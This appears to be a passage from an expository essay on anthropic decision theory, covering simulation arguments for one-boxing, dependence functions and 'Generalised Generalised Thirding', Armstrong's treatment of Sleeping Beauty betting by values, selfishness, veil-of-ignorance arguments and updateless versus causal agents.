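### A predictor that is right three times in four

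Cooper and colleagues next consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. One-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected payoff of $750,000 against $251,000 for two-boxing. They model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes.

The model has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one decision on heads and two on tails, so the agent's credence that it is the simulation depends on its rule for self-locating belief.

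| Belief rule | Credence in being the simulation | Causal advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| SIA (thirding) | 1/3 | 1/3 · 1,000,000 − 2/3 · 1,000 ≈ $332,667 |
| SSA, minimal class (halfing) | 1/4 | 1/4 · 1,000,000 − 3/4 · 1,000 = $249,250 |

Both rules lead CDT to one-box, but only because the million is so large. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. A causal thirder would value one-boxing at $167 more than two-boxing and choose it, while a causal halfer would value it at $125 less and two-box. The thirder chooses the better policy whatever the size of the prize, because the difference the thirder calculates, multiplied by the average number of decisions (1.5), always equals the ex ante difference between the policies.

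### Dependence functions

Cooper and colleagues use "dependence functions" to describe the links between an agent and its surroundings, in order to find out how far this method extends. A dependant is anything whose behaviour the agent can partly infer from its own policy, such as a copy, a twin or a predictor. Its dependence function F takes the agent's policy and returns the dependant's policy. If p is the probability that the agent one-boxes, an exact copy has F(p) = p, and the 75% predictor fills the box with probability F(p) = 1/4 + p/2. The function does not specify whether the link comes from a simulation, shared genes or something else.

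Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and decides on two separate wakings. If she defects on either, she incriminates Dorothea. Dorothea wants only to maximise her own payoff:

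| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Defecting adds 2 to Dorothea's payoff, and Theodora's cooperating both times adds 3, so the ex ante value of Dorothea's policy is

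V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)²

Ordinary CDT tells her to defect. For CDT to recommend anything else, she must give some credence to being inside Theodora's decision.

### Three ways to model a dependant with simulations

The first approach is to find a set of simulations that reproduces F exactly. Suppose that on each waking Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority did and with probability 1/6 does the opposite. Theodora then cooperates with probability F(p) for every p. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

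If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her vote matters only when the other two simulations on that waking disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then changes Theodora's chance of cooperating on that waking by 2/3. This helps the real Dorothea, by 3, only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

6/7 · 3 · 2/3 · 2p(1 − p) · F(p) − 1/7 · 2

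This is one-seventh of the slope of V, just as the theorem for exact copies requires. It gives three ratifiable policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Ex ante value | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest of any policy | yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19, the highest | yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | no |

A Dorothea who expects to cooperate with probability 0.88, the best policy, has no reason to change. But she also has no reason to change if she expects always to defect, because the other two simulations would outvote her. Always cooperating is not ratifiable for the same reason. If the other two simulations are sure to cooperate, her own vote changes nothing, and she may as well collect the 2 for defecting if she is real. At 0.36, the worst policy, she is indifferent between her two acts. The simulation argument can therefore give a CDT agent a reason to follow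 the best policy, but CDT still permits the worst one.

The exact method works only if F can be written as a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. The 75% predictor meets this condition because its function is 3/4 · p + 1/4 · (1 − p). The method fails for 4p(1 − p), which no number of simulations could produce. This function equals 0 at p = 0, so a dependant that saw every simulation defect would have to defect. But it equals 1 at p = 1/2, so the dependant would have to cooperate for certain, even though all N simulations would defect with probability 1/2^N.

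Cooper and colleagues also give a version of the twin problem that fails this condition. Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both wakings with the same overall probability, so F(p) for each waking is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. The value of Dorothea's policy is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always try to cooperate. But F(p) is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it.

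The second approach is an approximation in which Theodora runs N simulations, finds the fraction that cooperate, and applies F to that fraction. If three out of four cooperate, she cooperates with probability F(0.75). If F is continuous, the model approaches the true function as N grows. In the drugged-twin case, the causal advantage of cooperating is about 0.8/(2N + 1), so for large enough N, always cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

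In general, some sequence of ratifiable policies from the approximate problems approaches the best policies of the real problem. This guarantee is limited because many other policies are also the limit of some odd sequence. An approximation can wiggle slightly while staying close to F, and each wiggle can make another policy ratifiable. Unlike these other policies, the best policy is the limit of a suitable sequence whichever approximations one uses.

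The third approach relies on the fact that a CDT agent considers only small departures from the policy it expects to follow. The simulations therefore need to match F only near that policy, and their number can differ between policies. Dorothea would regard her policy as evidence about this number but not as a cause of it. The method works when F is differentiable, which means it has a well-defined slope at each policy. For a drugged Dorothea who expects always to cooperate, one simulation per waking is enough. She assigns probability 2/3 to being simulated, where cooperating gains 1.2, and 1/3 to being real, where it loses 1.6. The expected gain from cooperating is about 0.27, so she cooperates.

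### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Having shown that only the slope of F matters, Cooper and colleagues drop the simulations. Their final proposal extends SIA, which game theorists call generalised thirding, so they call it Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT). It describes each dependant by two quantities, a weight ρ and a transformation τ. With two acts, C and D, they must satisfy

F(p + ε(q − p)) ≈ F(p) + ε · ρ · [q · τ(C) + (1 − q) · τ(D) − F(p)]

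for any probability q and small ε. As the agent's policy moves towards an act, the dependant's policy moves towards τ of that act, at ρ times the rate. The agent's credence in being at a particular point in the problem is proportional to ρ times the expected number of times a dependant reaches that point. An agent that supposes itself to be the dependant treats taking act C as making the dependant cooperate with probability τ(C). For an exact copy, one can set ρ to 1 and let τ leave the act unchanged, which gives ordinary SIA.

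If F is differentiable, suitable weights always exist, and CDT endorses exactly the policies from which no small shift raises V to first order. These include every ex ante optimal policy.

But many different weights satisfy the equation. Suppose the drugged Dorothea expects always to cooperate, and give her own position a weight of 1:

| Weight on each of Theodora's wakings | Credence in being Theodora | Gain from cooperating if Theodora | Loss if herself | Overall advantage |
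|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

A larger weight makes Dorothea more confident that she is Theodora but reduces the influence she thinks she would then have. The two effects offset, so she should cooperate under either weight. The simulation models allow the same freedom, since one can always add a simulation that Theodora ignores. The problem therefore does not determine how confident Dorothea should be that she is Theodora.

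| Approach | What F must be | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulations | a polynomial with non-negative coefficients | every best policy is ratifiable |
| Ever better approximations | continuous | some ratifiable policies approach the best ones |
| Simulations that match F locally | differentiable | every best policy is ratifiable |
| GGT | differentiable | every best policy is ratifiable |

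A predictor with the agent's source code could read the probabilities directly, so it might not need samples. But Cooper and colleagues use an example to show that it doesn't work to simplify the approach by letting a simulated agent choose a whole policy and applying F to that policy. In the example, an agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes. The predictor runs four simulations. If all four choose the same box, it puts $3 in the other one, and if all four decline, it puts $3 in a random box. Otherwise it leaves both empty. The best policy is to pay about 4.6% of the time and to favour one box over the other by roughly four to one. But if a simulated agent could set the predictor's view of its whole policy, it would want to choose the less favoured box every time, so that the $3 went into the favoured one. The real agent would also want the less favoured box, because that box is more likely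 to contain the money. The best policy is therefore not ratifiable on this simpler approach, although it is under GGT.

### Problems that no such belief can solve

All these methods require F to be at least continuous. To show why, Cooper and colleagues describe an agent with a bottle of wine. The day before, a demon poisoned the wine if it predicted that the agent would drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

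An agent that expects to follow this policy is certain that the wine is safe. If the agent is real, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. CDT therefore tells it to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that every theory of self-locating belief leads to this result if it meets two modest conditions. The first is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and regards its own act as affecting what that copy does. The second is that the agent gives no credence to situations that its policy rules out.

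The difficulty comes from the jump in the demon's behaviour at zero. Suppose the demon instead ran N simulations and poisoned the wine if any of them drank. F would then be continuous, and the best policy would be to drink with probability of about 1/(202N), which CDT could endorse. The jump would require a demon that could detect any chance of drinking, however small.

The agent and its dependants must also randomise independently. Suppose a predictor runs a single simulation of an agent that can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, and puts $3 in the box the simulation does not choose. If the simulation declines, the predictor puts the $3 in a box at random. With independent randomisation, the agent should pay and choose a box at random, for an expected profit of $0.50. But if its random choices always match the simulation's, any box it opens will be empty, so it should decline. A causal agent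 will not. Whatever it believes about the simulation, if it is real it expects a profit from opening the box the simulation is less likely to choose. If it is the simulation and expects the real agent to decline, it is indifferent. No belief about its own behaviour would make it prefer declining, as long as it thinks it might be real and does not treat its existence as evidence about what the simulation did.

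### Evidence that one is real

Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that a simulation would no longer serve its purpose if it could tell that it was a simulation. This answers the objection that an agent might have good evidence that it is not one. A simulated agent that knew it was simulated could one-box to get the box filled, and the real agent, knowing it was real, could then take both boxes, making the prediction wrong. For the predictor to be reliable, any evidence that could affect the choice must therefore look the same to both agents.

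In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated agent would find on opening the box, and another asked why the predictor would not end the simulation once it had its answer. If the predictor did end it then, an agent that found itself counting the money would know that it was real, but it would learn this too late to use it in making its choice.

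Treutlein's reply assumes that the predictor uses a simulation, which the agent may have reason to doubt. A reader of Aaronson's 2005 post objected that predicting one choice need not involve simulating a whole person. If the simulation argument became famous, the predictor could check whether the agent had read and accepted it. Aaronson answered that a person could base the choice on any memory at all, so predicting it in general would require a full copy of the person. But another reader pointed out that people have limited computing power, so they cannot base a choice on just anything. Neal asks those who doubt that a simulation is needed for at least a hint of how anyone could predict so accurately without one.

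Neal's challenge is strongest against a predictor that is almost never wrong. A predictor that is right 75% of the time could be a psychologist with a questionnaire, which gives the agent little reason to think it is a simulation. Yet the ex ante case for one-boxing is the same as for an equally accurate predictor that tossed a coin and ran simulations. With a million dollars in the box, CDT tells even an agent that is 99.8% sure it is real to one-box, so the agent would need very strong evidence that it is real before CDT favored two-boxing. With $2,500 in the box, CDT favors one-boxing only if the agent's credence that it is a simulation exceeds 2/7, and a questionnaire would hardly justify that.

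Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. Whether something counts as the agent might depend only on how it behaves or functions, and in that case a prediction certain to match the agent's act would count as a copy. They also note that CDT can fail to reach the best policy if the agent gives credence only to being in positions that share its evidence. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear differently coloured shoes, each knows which one she is, but their choices may be as closely linked as if their shoes matched. GGT therefore allows an agent to give credence to being someone whose evidence visibly differs from its own.

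This answers the objection only by changing what the credence means. Dorothea knows her own name and knows that she will decide only once, so she has excellent evidence that she is not Theodora. GGT may still require a credence of 2/3 or 4/5 in being Theodora, and no fact about either twin determines which. These figures work better as a way to make CDT's calculation follow the slope of V than as an estimate of where Dorothea is. The simulation argument is more convincing when the agent thinks someone may actually be running a copy of it, because the uncertainty then comes from the situation rather than from the answer the theory is meant to reach.

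Even then, an agent who might be the simulation needs a reason to care what the real agent receives. Neal assumes that the simulated agent has sympathy for the real one, or intended to give the money to charity all along. GGT evaluates every position by Dorothea's payoff, even those where she supposes that she is Theodora. If she thought she might be Theodora and cared only about herself, it is unclear why she would want to shorten Dorothea's sentence.

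## How the right bet depends on whom an agent cares about

The simulation argument gives an agent a reason to one-box only if it cares what the real agent receives. Sleeping Beauty's bets rested on a similar assumption, that she cares equally about money won on Monday and on Tuesday. Equal concern is harder to assume in the incubator, where tails produces two people. Stuart Armstrong built a theory around this point at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Anthropic decision theory I* (Armstrong, 2011) introduced a near-final version, and the Institute published a revision in 2017.

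Anthropic decision theory uses the non-anthropic probability of each world, the agent's utility function, and the fact that identical copies make the same decision. It doesn't use self-locating credences. Armstrong regards it as the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He supports its verdicts with three principles and works out how those verdicts change with the agent's values.

### Three principles

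Under the principle of anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. The agent might do this by putting money in escrow, rewriting its own decision procedure, or simply resolving to be consistent. Beauty can therefore bind herself on Sunday for both days, but she cannot bind herself on Monday for Tuesday, because by then she will have forgotten the commitment.

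The principle of irrelevant outside details extends this to agents with no past. If two problems give identical agents the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about. Armstrong motivates this by imagining a second drug that makes Beauty forget everything before Monday but leaves her knowledge and preferences unchanged. She would have no reason to buy those memories back for just long enough to make her decision.

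The principle of irrelevant inside details applies to copies whose interests conflict. Identical copies cannot make different choices, so some combinations of choices are impossible. If two problems allow the same combinations, and each combination gives every agent the same utility in both, the agents should decide the same way in both. A causal decision theorist can object that the principle brings in evidential reasoning, because it lets each copy count on the others to choose as it does. Armstrong replies that even causal agents would want others, including their own future copies, to follow the principle, and that selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. But a causal agent can want everyone else to keep the deal and still see no reason to keep it itself.

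### What the coupon is worth

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. (The seller is a machine because an altruist would also care about a human seller's profit.) What is the most she should pay?

Suppose first that she cares only about some cause, such as making paperclips, and will spend all her money on it. On Sunday she can work out that if she pays x at each waking, she will lose x on heads and gain 1 − x twice on tails. The expected gain for the cause is

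1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2 · (1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should therefore buy at any price below £2/3, and diachronic consistency implies that she will. The same calculation applies if she is a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize everyone's total welfare, or if she cares only about the total welfare of her own copies.

A copy-altruistic average utilitarian cares about the average welfare of her copies, and regards Monday's Beauty and Tuesday's Beauty as two people. On tails each of them gains 1 − x, so the average gain is 1 − x. The expected value of buying is 1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, so she should pay at most £1/2.

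A thirder who bets at her credences would pay up to £2/3, and a halfer up to £1/2. The two utilitarians pay these same prices without having to form a credence about the coin. Their prices differ because they combine the copies' gains differently.

In the incubator case, nobody exists beforehand to make these plans, so the argument also needs the principle of irrelevant outside details. We can imagine an earlier Beauty whom the incubator copies once or twice. Adding her does not change the choices, consequences or probabilities, so the people in the rooms should pay what she would have wanted them to pay. Anyone who thinks a plan binds only those who once had reason to make it will reject this step, because the principle treats having had an earlier self as an irrelevant detail.

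### Adding outsiders to the average

Suppose that Beauty averages over everyone, including k outsiders whom the bet does not affect. Buying then lowers average welfare by x/(1 + k) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + k) on tails. Setting the expected change to zero gives her highest price:

x = (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k)

This is £1/2 if there are no outsiders, about £0.65 if there are ten, and approaches £2/3 as their number grows. SSA gives the same expression for the probability of tails when the reference class includes k bystanders. Armstrong concludes that SSA's sensitivity to the reference class closely resembles a familiar problem for average utilitarians, whose decisions depend on whom they include in the average.

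The difficulty is less arbitrary in its ethical form, because an average utilitarian who cares about everybody has to average over everybody. In a world with billions of other people, a Beauty who does this would pay almost £2/3. £1/2 is the right price only if she averages over her copies alone or nobody else exists.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives this drift towards 2/3 a more general basis by proving that average utilitarianism approaches a "critical-level" view as the background population grows. On that view, each life counts for the amount by which its welfare exceeds some level c, which here is the average welfare of the background population. Once that population is large enough, an average utilitarian ranks any two additions to it as the critical-level view does. Buying a coupon does not change how many people exist, so c cancels out of Beauty's calculation.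 She is left with the sum of the gains and losses, just as a total utilitarian would be.

### Two kinds of selfishness

In 2011 Armstrong argued that selfish copies should also pay £1/2. If each copy gains £1, the average gain is also £1, so a selfish agent should bet like an average utilitarian. A LessWrong contributor writing as Beluga disputed this in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* and defended a price of £2/3.

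Beluga's argument imagines two cells, each with a gnome who is there before the coin toss. On heads the incubator puts one person in one of the cells, and on tails it puts a person in each. Each gnome wants whoever appears in its cell to have as much money as possible. There is a 1/4 chance that the coin lands heads and a person appears in a given gnome's cell, a 1/4 chance that it lands heads and the cell stays empty, and a 1/2 chance that it lands tails. Before the toss, the gnome values a policy of advising its person to buy at

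1/4 · (−x) + 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4

This is positive below £2/3. If a person appears, the gnome raises its probability of tails to 2/3 by ordinary conditioning and gives the same advice. A selfish person has no obvious reason to ignore that advice.

The gnome can go wrong if the people are total utilitarians. A gnome that sees a person, and assumes that the gnome in the other cell will give the same advice, values buying at 1/3 · (−x) + 2/3 · 2 · (1 − x), so it recommends paying up to £4/5. This is a mistake because the gnome, after updating, ignores the case in which its own cell is empty and the person in the other cell buys a ticket and loses. Beluga points out that the same mistake led Alice to say "yea" in Psy-Kosh's charity problem. A selfish person's gnome doesn't care what happens when its cell is empty, so it can update without ignoring anything it cares about.

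One can object that introducing the gnomes adds the assumption that there are two of them however the coin lands. Their advice could change if their number depended on the toss. The fixed number also makes it meaningful to ask what would have happened in this cell if the coin had landed heads. Someone who identifies as a particular person who might never have existed will accept that question. Others will say that whoever existed on heads would have been them.

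In the 2017 version, Armstrong separates these two attitudes. He names the possible people Sleeping Beauty (SB) and Snow White (SW). On heads the incubator creates one of them, each equally likely, and on tails it creates both. If SB is physically selfish, she cares only about SB, and a world that contains only SW is worth nothing to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, since that person has exactly her psychology, but only about herself on tails. The table shows what buying the coupon is worth to SB.

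| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only SB exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only SW exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

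Psychological selfishness gives the same values as average utilitarianism in every world, so the principle of irrelevant inside details implies the same price for both. A physically selfish agent's expected value is half the total utilitarian's, and halving a utility function does not change which choice maximizes it, so these two agents also share a price. This second match does not fully meet the principle's requirements, because the two agents' values differ within the heads worlds and agree only after averaging over them.

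The factor of two matters for an agent with mixed motives. If Beauty gives equal weight to the average-utilitarian and total-utilitarian columns, she will pay up to £0.60. Replacing the total-utilitarian column with the physically selfish one lowers the limit to about £0.57.

The disagreement also appears when one tries to build selfishness out of simpler attitudes. Armstrong treats psychological selfishness as an even mixture of total utilitarianism and the attitude of a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", who on tails wants her copy to lose as much as she wants to win herself. Her gains and her copy's therefore cancel on tails, while on heads she is alone and loses x, so she values buying at −x/2. Averaging that with the total utilitarian's 1 − 3x/2 gives 1/2 − x, so the price is £1/2. One of Beluga's readers defines the hostile attitude so that SB also welcomes SW's loss in the heads world where SB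 does not exist. Her gains and losses then cancel overall, and buying is worth 0 to her. The average becomes 1/2 − 3x/4, which gives a price of £2/3. Neither calculation shows which price is right for a selfish agent, because each depends on an assumption about how she values the heads world that contains only SW.

Armstrong takes the confusion as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept. He would use an agent's preferences, rather than a theory of personal identity, to infer what it counts as itself. This fits the incubator, where there is no shared past to make it true that the person created on heads would have been SB. But it means that an agent cannot work out how much to pay from the instruction "be selfish" alone.

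### Behind the veil of ignorance

The physically selfish agent's calculation includes a world in which it does not exist. Armstrong compares this to the "veil of ignorance", a device for thinking about justice, and doubts that people behind such a veil can be ignorant of whether they exist.

In the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, people choose how to arrange their society without knowing which of its members they are. According to *Original position arguments*, Harsanyi held that someone in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely and maximise expected utility. If a person has an equal chance of being anyone, their expected welfare equals the average, so they would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls used a thicker veil, behind which people cannot assign any probability to being one person or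 another. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off as well off as possible. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, disputes that conclusion even for people who have no such probabilities.

Under Rawls's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible, Beauty would not buy the coupon at any price, since she can lose money only by buying. But Rawls recommended that rule only under special conditions, and Beauty is given the probability of each world, so the comparison with Harsanyi is more useful.

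When the number of people is fixed, maximising the average and maximising the total lead to the same choice, because the total is the average multiplied by a constant. They can lead to different choices when the number can change. Course notes from Pomona College quote the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who held that a population should grow until total happiness is at its highest, even if average happiness falls.

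Which of these a self-interested person would choose behind a veil depends on whether that person might not have existed. Let T(w) be the total welfare in world w, n(w) the number of people in it, and M the number of people who could possibly exist. Someone who is certain to exist, and equally likely to be anyone in whichever world is real, has an expected welfare of

Σ P(w) · T(w)/n(w)

which is the expected average. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the M possible people exists in w with probability n(w)/M. If not existing counts as 0, the expected welfare is

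Σ P(w) · n(w)/M · T(w)/n(w) = 1/M · Σ P(w) · T(w)

which is the expected total divided by a constant. With two possible people, these formulas value the coupon at 1/2 − x and 1/2 − 3x/4, exactly as the psychologically selfish and physically selfish agents do. The dispute about selfishness is therefore the same as the dispute about whether the veil covers one's own existence.

Counting non-existence as 0 is a substantial assumption. If it counts as c instead, the second formula ranks policies by a critical-level view with c as the level. The coupon's price stays at £2/3 because buying it doesn't change how many people exist, but c would matter for any decision that does.

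Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, ask how much each generation should save for the next. They assume that just principles are those that self-interested people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. If these people believe that their choice causes later generations to exist, they can infer that they belong to the first generation, because they exist whatever they choose. They would then save nothing. Gustafsson and Mogensen avoid this result by having people treat their choice as evidence of which principles govern society throughout its history. Choosing to save is then good news, because it suggests that earlier generations saved too.

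Their probabilities still matter. In one example, a first generation that saves nothing has welfare 5 and no descendants. If it saves, its welfare is 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size follows with welfare 13.

| How a person behind the veil reasons | Value of saving | Compared with 5 for not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation is equally likely to be mine, judged by how it fares if it exists | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | save |
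| Each of the three possible positions is equally likely, as a thirder would say | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | indifferent |
| Each outcome keeps its probability, and I am equally likely to be anyone in it, as a halfer would say | 1/2 · 7 + 1/2 · 1 = 4 | do not save |

The thirder's rule divides expected total welfare by expected population. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject it because it can lead to a plan that is worse for everyone, however chance turns out. Suppose the first generation must choose between two routes. On the first route, it has no descendants and gets 1 or 17, with equal probability. On the second, there is an even chance that it gets 18 and has no descendants. Otherwise, it can either get 2 and have no descendants, or create another generation so that the two average 3. If it follows the thirder's rule, it will create the second generation at that point. Foreseeing this, it values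 the second route at an expected total of 12 divided by an expected population of 1.5, which is 8. The first route is worth 9, so it takes the first. But it could have taken the second route and then declined to have descendants, which would have given the same people 2 instead of 1, or 18 instead of 17.

Judging outcomes by the average avoids this, since the riskier route is then worth 1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 18 = 10.5. The rule that gives each generation an equal chance fails a similar test, so Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that people behind the veil would maximise expected average welfare.

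Their argument does not show that the average is better than the total, because a total utilitarian also takes the riskier route, with an expected total of 12 against 9. Total welfare is missing from their list because everyone behind their veil is certain to exist. They exclude merely possible people partly because such people would have a say over principles that never govern them, and partly because it may make no sense to compare existing with never existing. If that comparison makes sense, a self-interested person behind a veil that includes merely possible people has a reason to maximise the total.

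### Agents who are not copies

The three principles apply only to identical agents, who know that they will decide alike. To cover other agents, Armstrong introduces "linkings", which are restrictions on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will choose the same act". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true.

Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will choose the same act. Each prefers joint cooperation to joint defection, so both cooperate and the belief is true. If they instead believe that they will choose opposite acts, each wants to be the one who defects, so both defect and the belief is false. The first belief is a self-confirming linking, because the players make it true by acting on it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts such a linking with any agent willing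 to do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the non-anthropic probabilities.

The link between agents' decisions can hold for some choices and fail for others. In Armstrong's example, the people offered the coupon all care about the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. They can safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it, but not if it is 68p. If they assumed it at 68p, someone who liked the colour would buy and someone who did not would refuse, making the assumption false. Without the assumption, neither of them buys, so they do decide alike, but they can't use this in their reasoning.

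Several self-confirming linkings may be available at once. One might give the first agent £6 and the second £4, another might reverse those amounts, and treating their choices as independent might give them £1 each. Both agents would prefer either linking to independence, but they disagree about which to adopt. Identical agents avoid this problem because neither can expect to gain at the other's expense if they follow the same strategy. Armstrong doesn't specify how to divide the gains, and accepts that the theory is incomplete without a fair or agreed method. Fallenstein wrote in *SUDT* that updateless theorists had some idea how to solve only very symmetric games.

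Dai posed a harder problem with three players, two updateless and one causal. Two of the three, chosen at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which kind of opponent it has. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An updateless player has an even chance of meeting the other updateless player, so its expected payoff from a policy of cooperating is 1/2 · 3 + 1/2 · 0 = 1.5. If both updateless players defected, they would get only 1, so they cooperate. The causal player defects and gets 5, because it always meets a cooperator.

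The causal player has no reason to become updateless, because all three would then cooperate and it would get only 3. This undermines a common argument for updateless theories, that any agent able to rewrite itself would adopt one. In a similar example from the discussion of Dai's problem, a child called Bob is born with a mutation that makes him a causal reasoner, in a large population whose members cooperate with anyone who looks like them. Bob does better than he would have without it.

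One response is that you always benefit when others wrongly believe their choices are linked to yours, just as you benefit from cheating when everyone trusts you. On this view, Bob gains from his neighbours' ignorance rather than from a better way of reasoning. Another suggestion is that updateless players could defect against everyone to discourage causal players from entering. That might influence a person choosing which program to enter in a tournament, but it would not stop causal players from arising by random mutation. With the payoffs above, it would also reduce what the updateless players now receive by a third.

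The right choice depends on whose payoff one is trying to raise. If one designer built all three players and cared about them equally, it would make them all updateless, since their average payoff would then be 3 instead of about 2.67. Armstrong argues for cooperation between agents who differ in the same way, by imagining a common ancestor who wants the best for all of them. The lone causal player cares only about itself, so the ancestor's preference gives it no reason to change.

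### A question about belief or about ethics

Beauty wants to know how likely it is that the coin landed heads, but Armstrong's theory tells her how to bet, depending on whom she cares about. One could object that this replaces a question about belief with one about ethics, since a person might want to know how the coin landed without wanting to bet on it.

Armstrong defends this by arguing that the usual ways of giving meaning to a probability fail here. If Beauty repeats the experiment many times, she can count how often she is right per waking or per toss, and the two counts give different frequencies. Betting arguments also fail, because those that favour SIA rely on an assumption about how much the copies value one another.

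A Beauty who wants only accurate beliefs faces the same difficulty, because she must still choose between totalling and averaging her scores. Suppose she gives tails a probability p on each waking, and scores log p if the coin landed tails and log(1 − p) if it landed heads. If she adds up her scores over all wakings, her expected total is 1/2 · log(1 − p) + 1/2 · 2 · log p, and the best p is 2/3. If she averages her scores within each experiment, the factor of 2 disappears and the best p is 1/2.

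The charge is nevertheless partly right. In ordinary cases, too, an agent's choices reveal only its probabilities and utilities in combination, and nobody concludes that it has no probabilities. Elga's argument for 1/3 and Conitzer's two-coin objection to the halfer rule concern how credences should fit together, and neither involves anyone's welfare. Armstrong's theory shows that an agent can act well without resolving this dispute, but not that the dispute has no answer. Beluga suggests keeping credence and action connected by treating "what is the probability of tails?" as a question about the odds at which a selfish agent should bet. But those odds depend on which of the two definitions of selfishness is used.

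Ethics is also not always the right word for what replaces belief. The physically and psychologically selfish agents are equally self-centred, but they disagree about whether a person created on heads would have been them. An agent devoted to paperclips pays £2/3 whatever it thinks about welfare or identity. Armstrong uses the theory to reinterpret two puzzles about large populations, the Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument, where the same differences in values have much larger effects.

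Armstrong derives betting odds from views about population ethics. Gustafsson and Mogensen do the reverse, deriving a view about population ethics from how likely a person behind the veil should think each position is. Using both arguments together would be circular, since average utilitarianism cannot support the halfer's odds if the only reason to accept it is that people behind the veil reason like halfers.

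Differences in values explain only part of the disagreement between causal and updateless agents. Some of Dai's readers go further and say they explain all of it, because a causal agent cares only about the copy it finds itself to be and an updateless agent cares about all of them. That account fits cases in which one copy makes a sacrifice so that another benefits. But in a prisoner's dilemma between twins who care nothing for each other, an updateless agent cooperates to shorten its own sentence. It does so because its choice is linked to its twin's, which is a separate matter from how much it cares about the twin.

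### Can indexical values last?

Updateless theories fit poorly with indexical values. Dai's utility function ranks complete histories of the world, which do not identify anyone as "me". An updateless agent can still favour one copy over another, but only if its utility function picks out that copy from the start and does not change with what the agent observes.

Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* considers three ways to build a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. In the second, the agent begins by caring about everyone, then stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations as it has. Both kinds of agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although beforehand they would have wanted to be agents that pay. The third design gives the agent a fixed utility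 function that contains a detailed description of the individual it should favour. This design is stable, but it does not explain human selfishness, because people are not born with such descriptions of themselves in their brains.

A simpler example in the discussion of the post needs no predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. If the egoist thinks beforehand that it is equally likely to become either copy, it values a policy of taking the single unit at 1/2 and a policy of giving the other copy two units at 1. But the copy that chooses will take the single unit. The egoist would therefore want to change its values before being copied.

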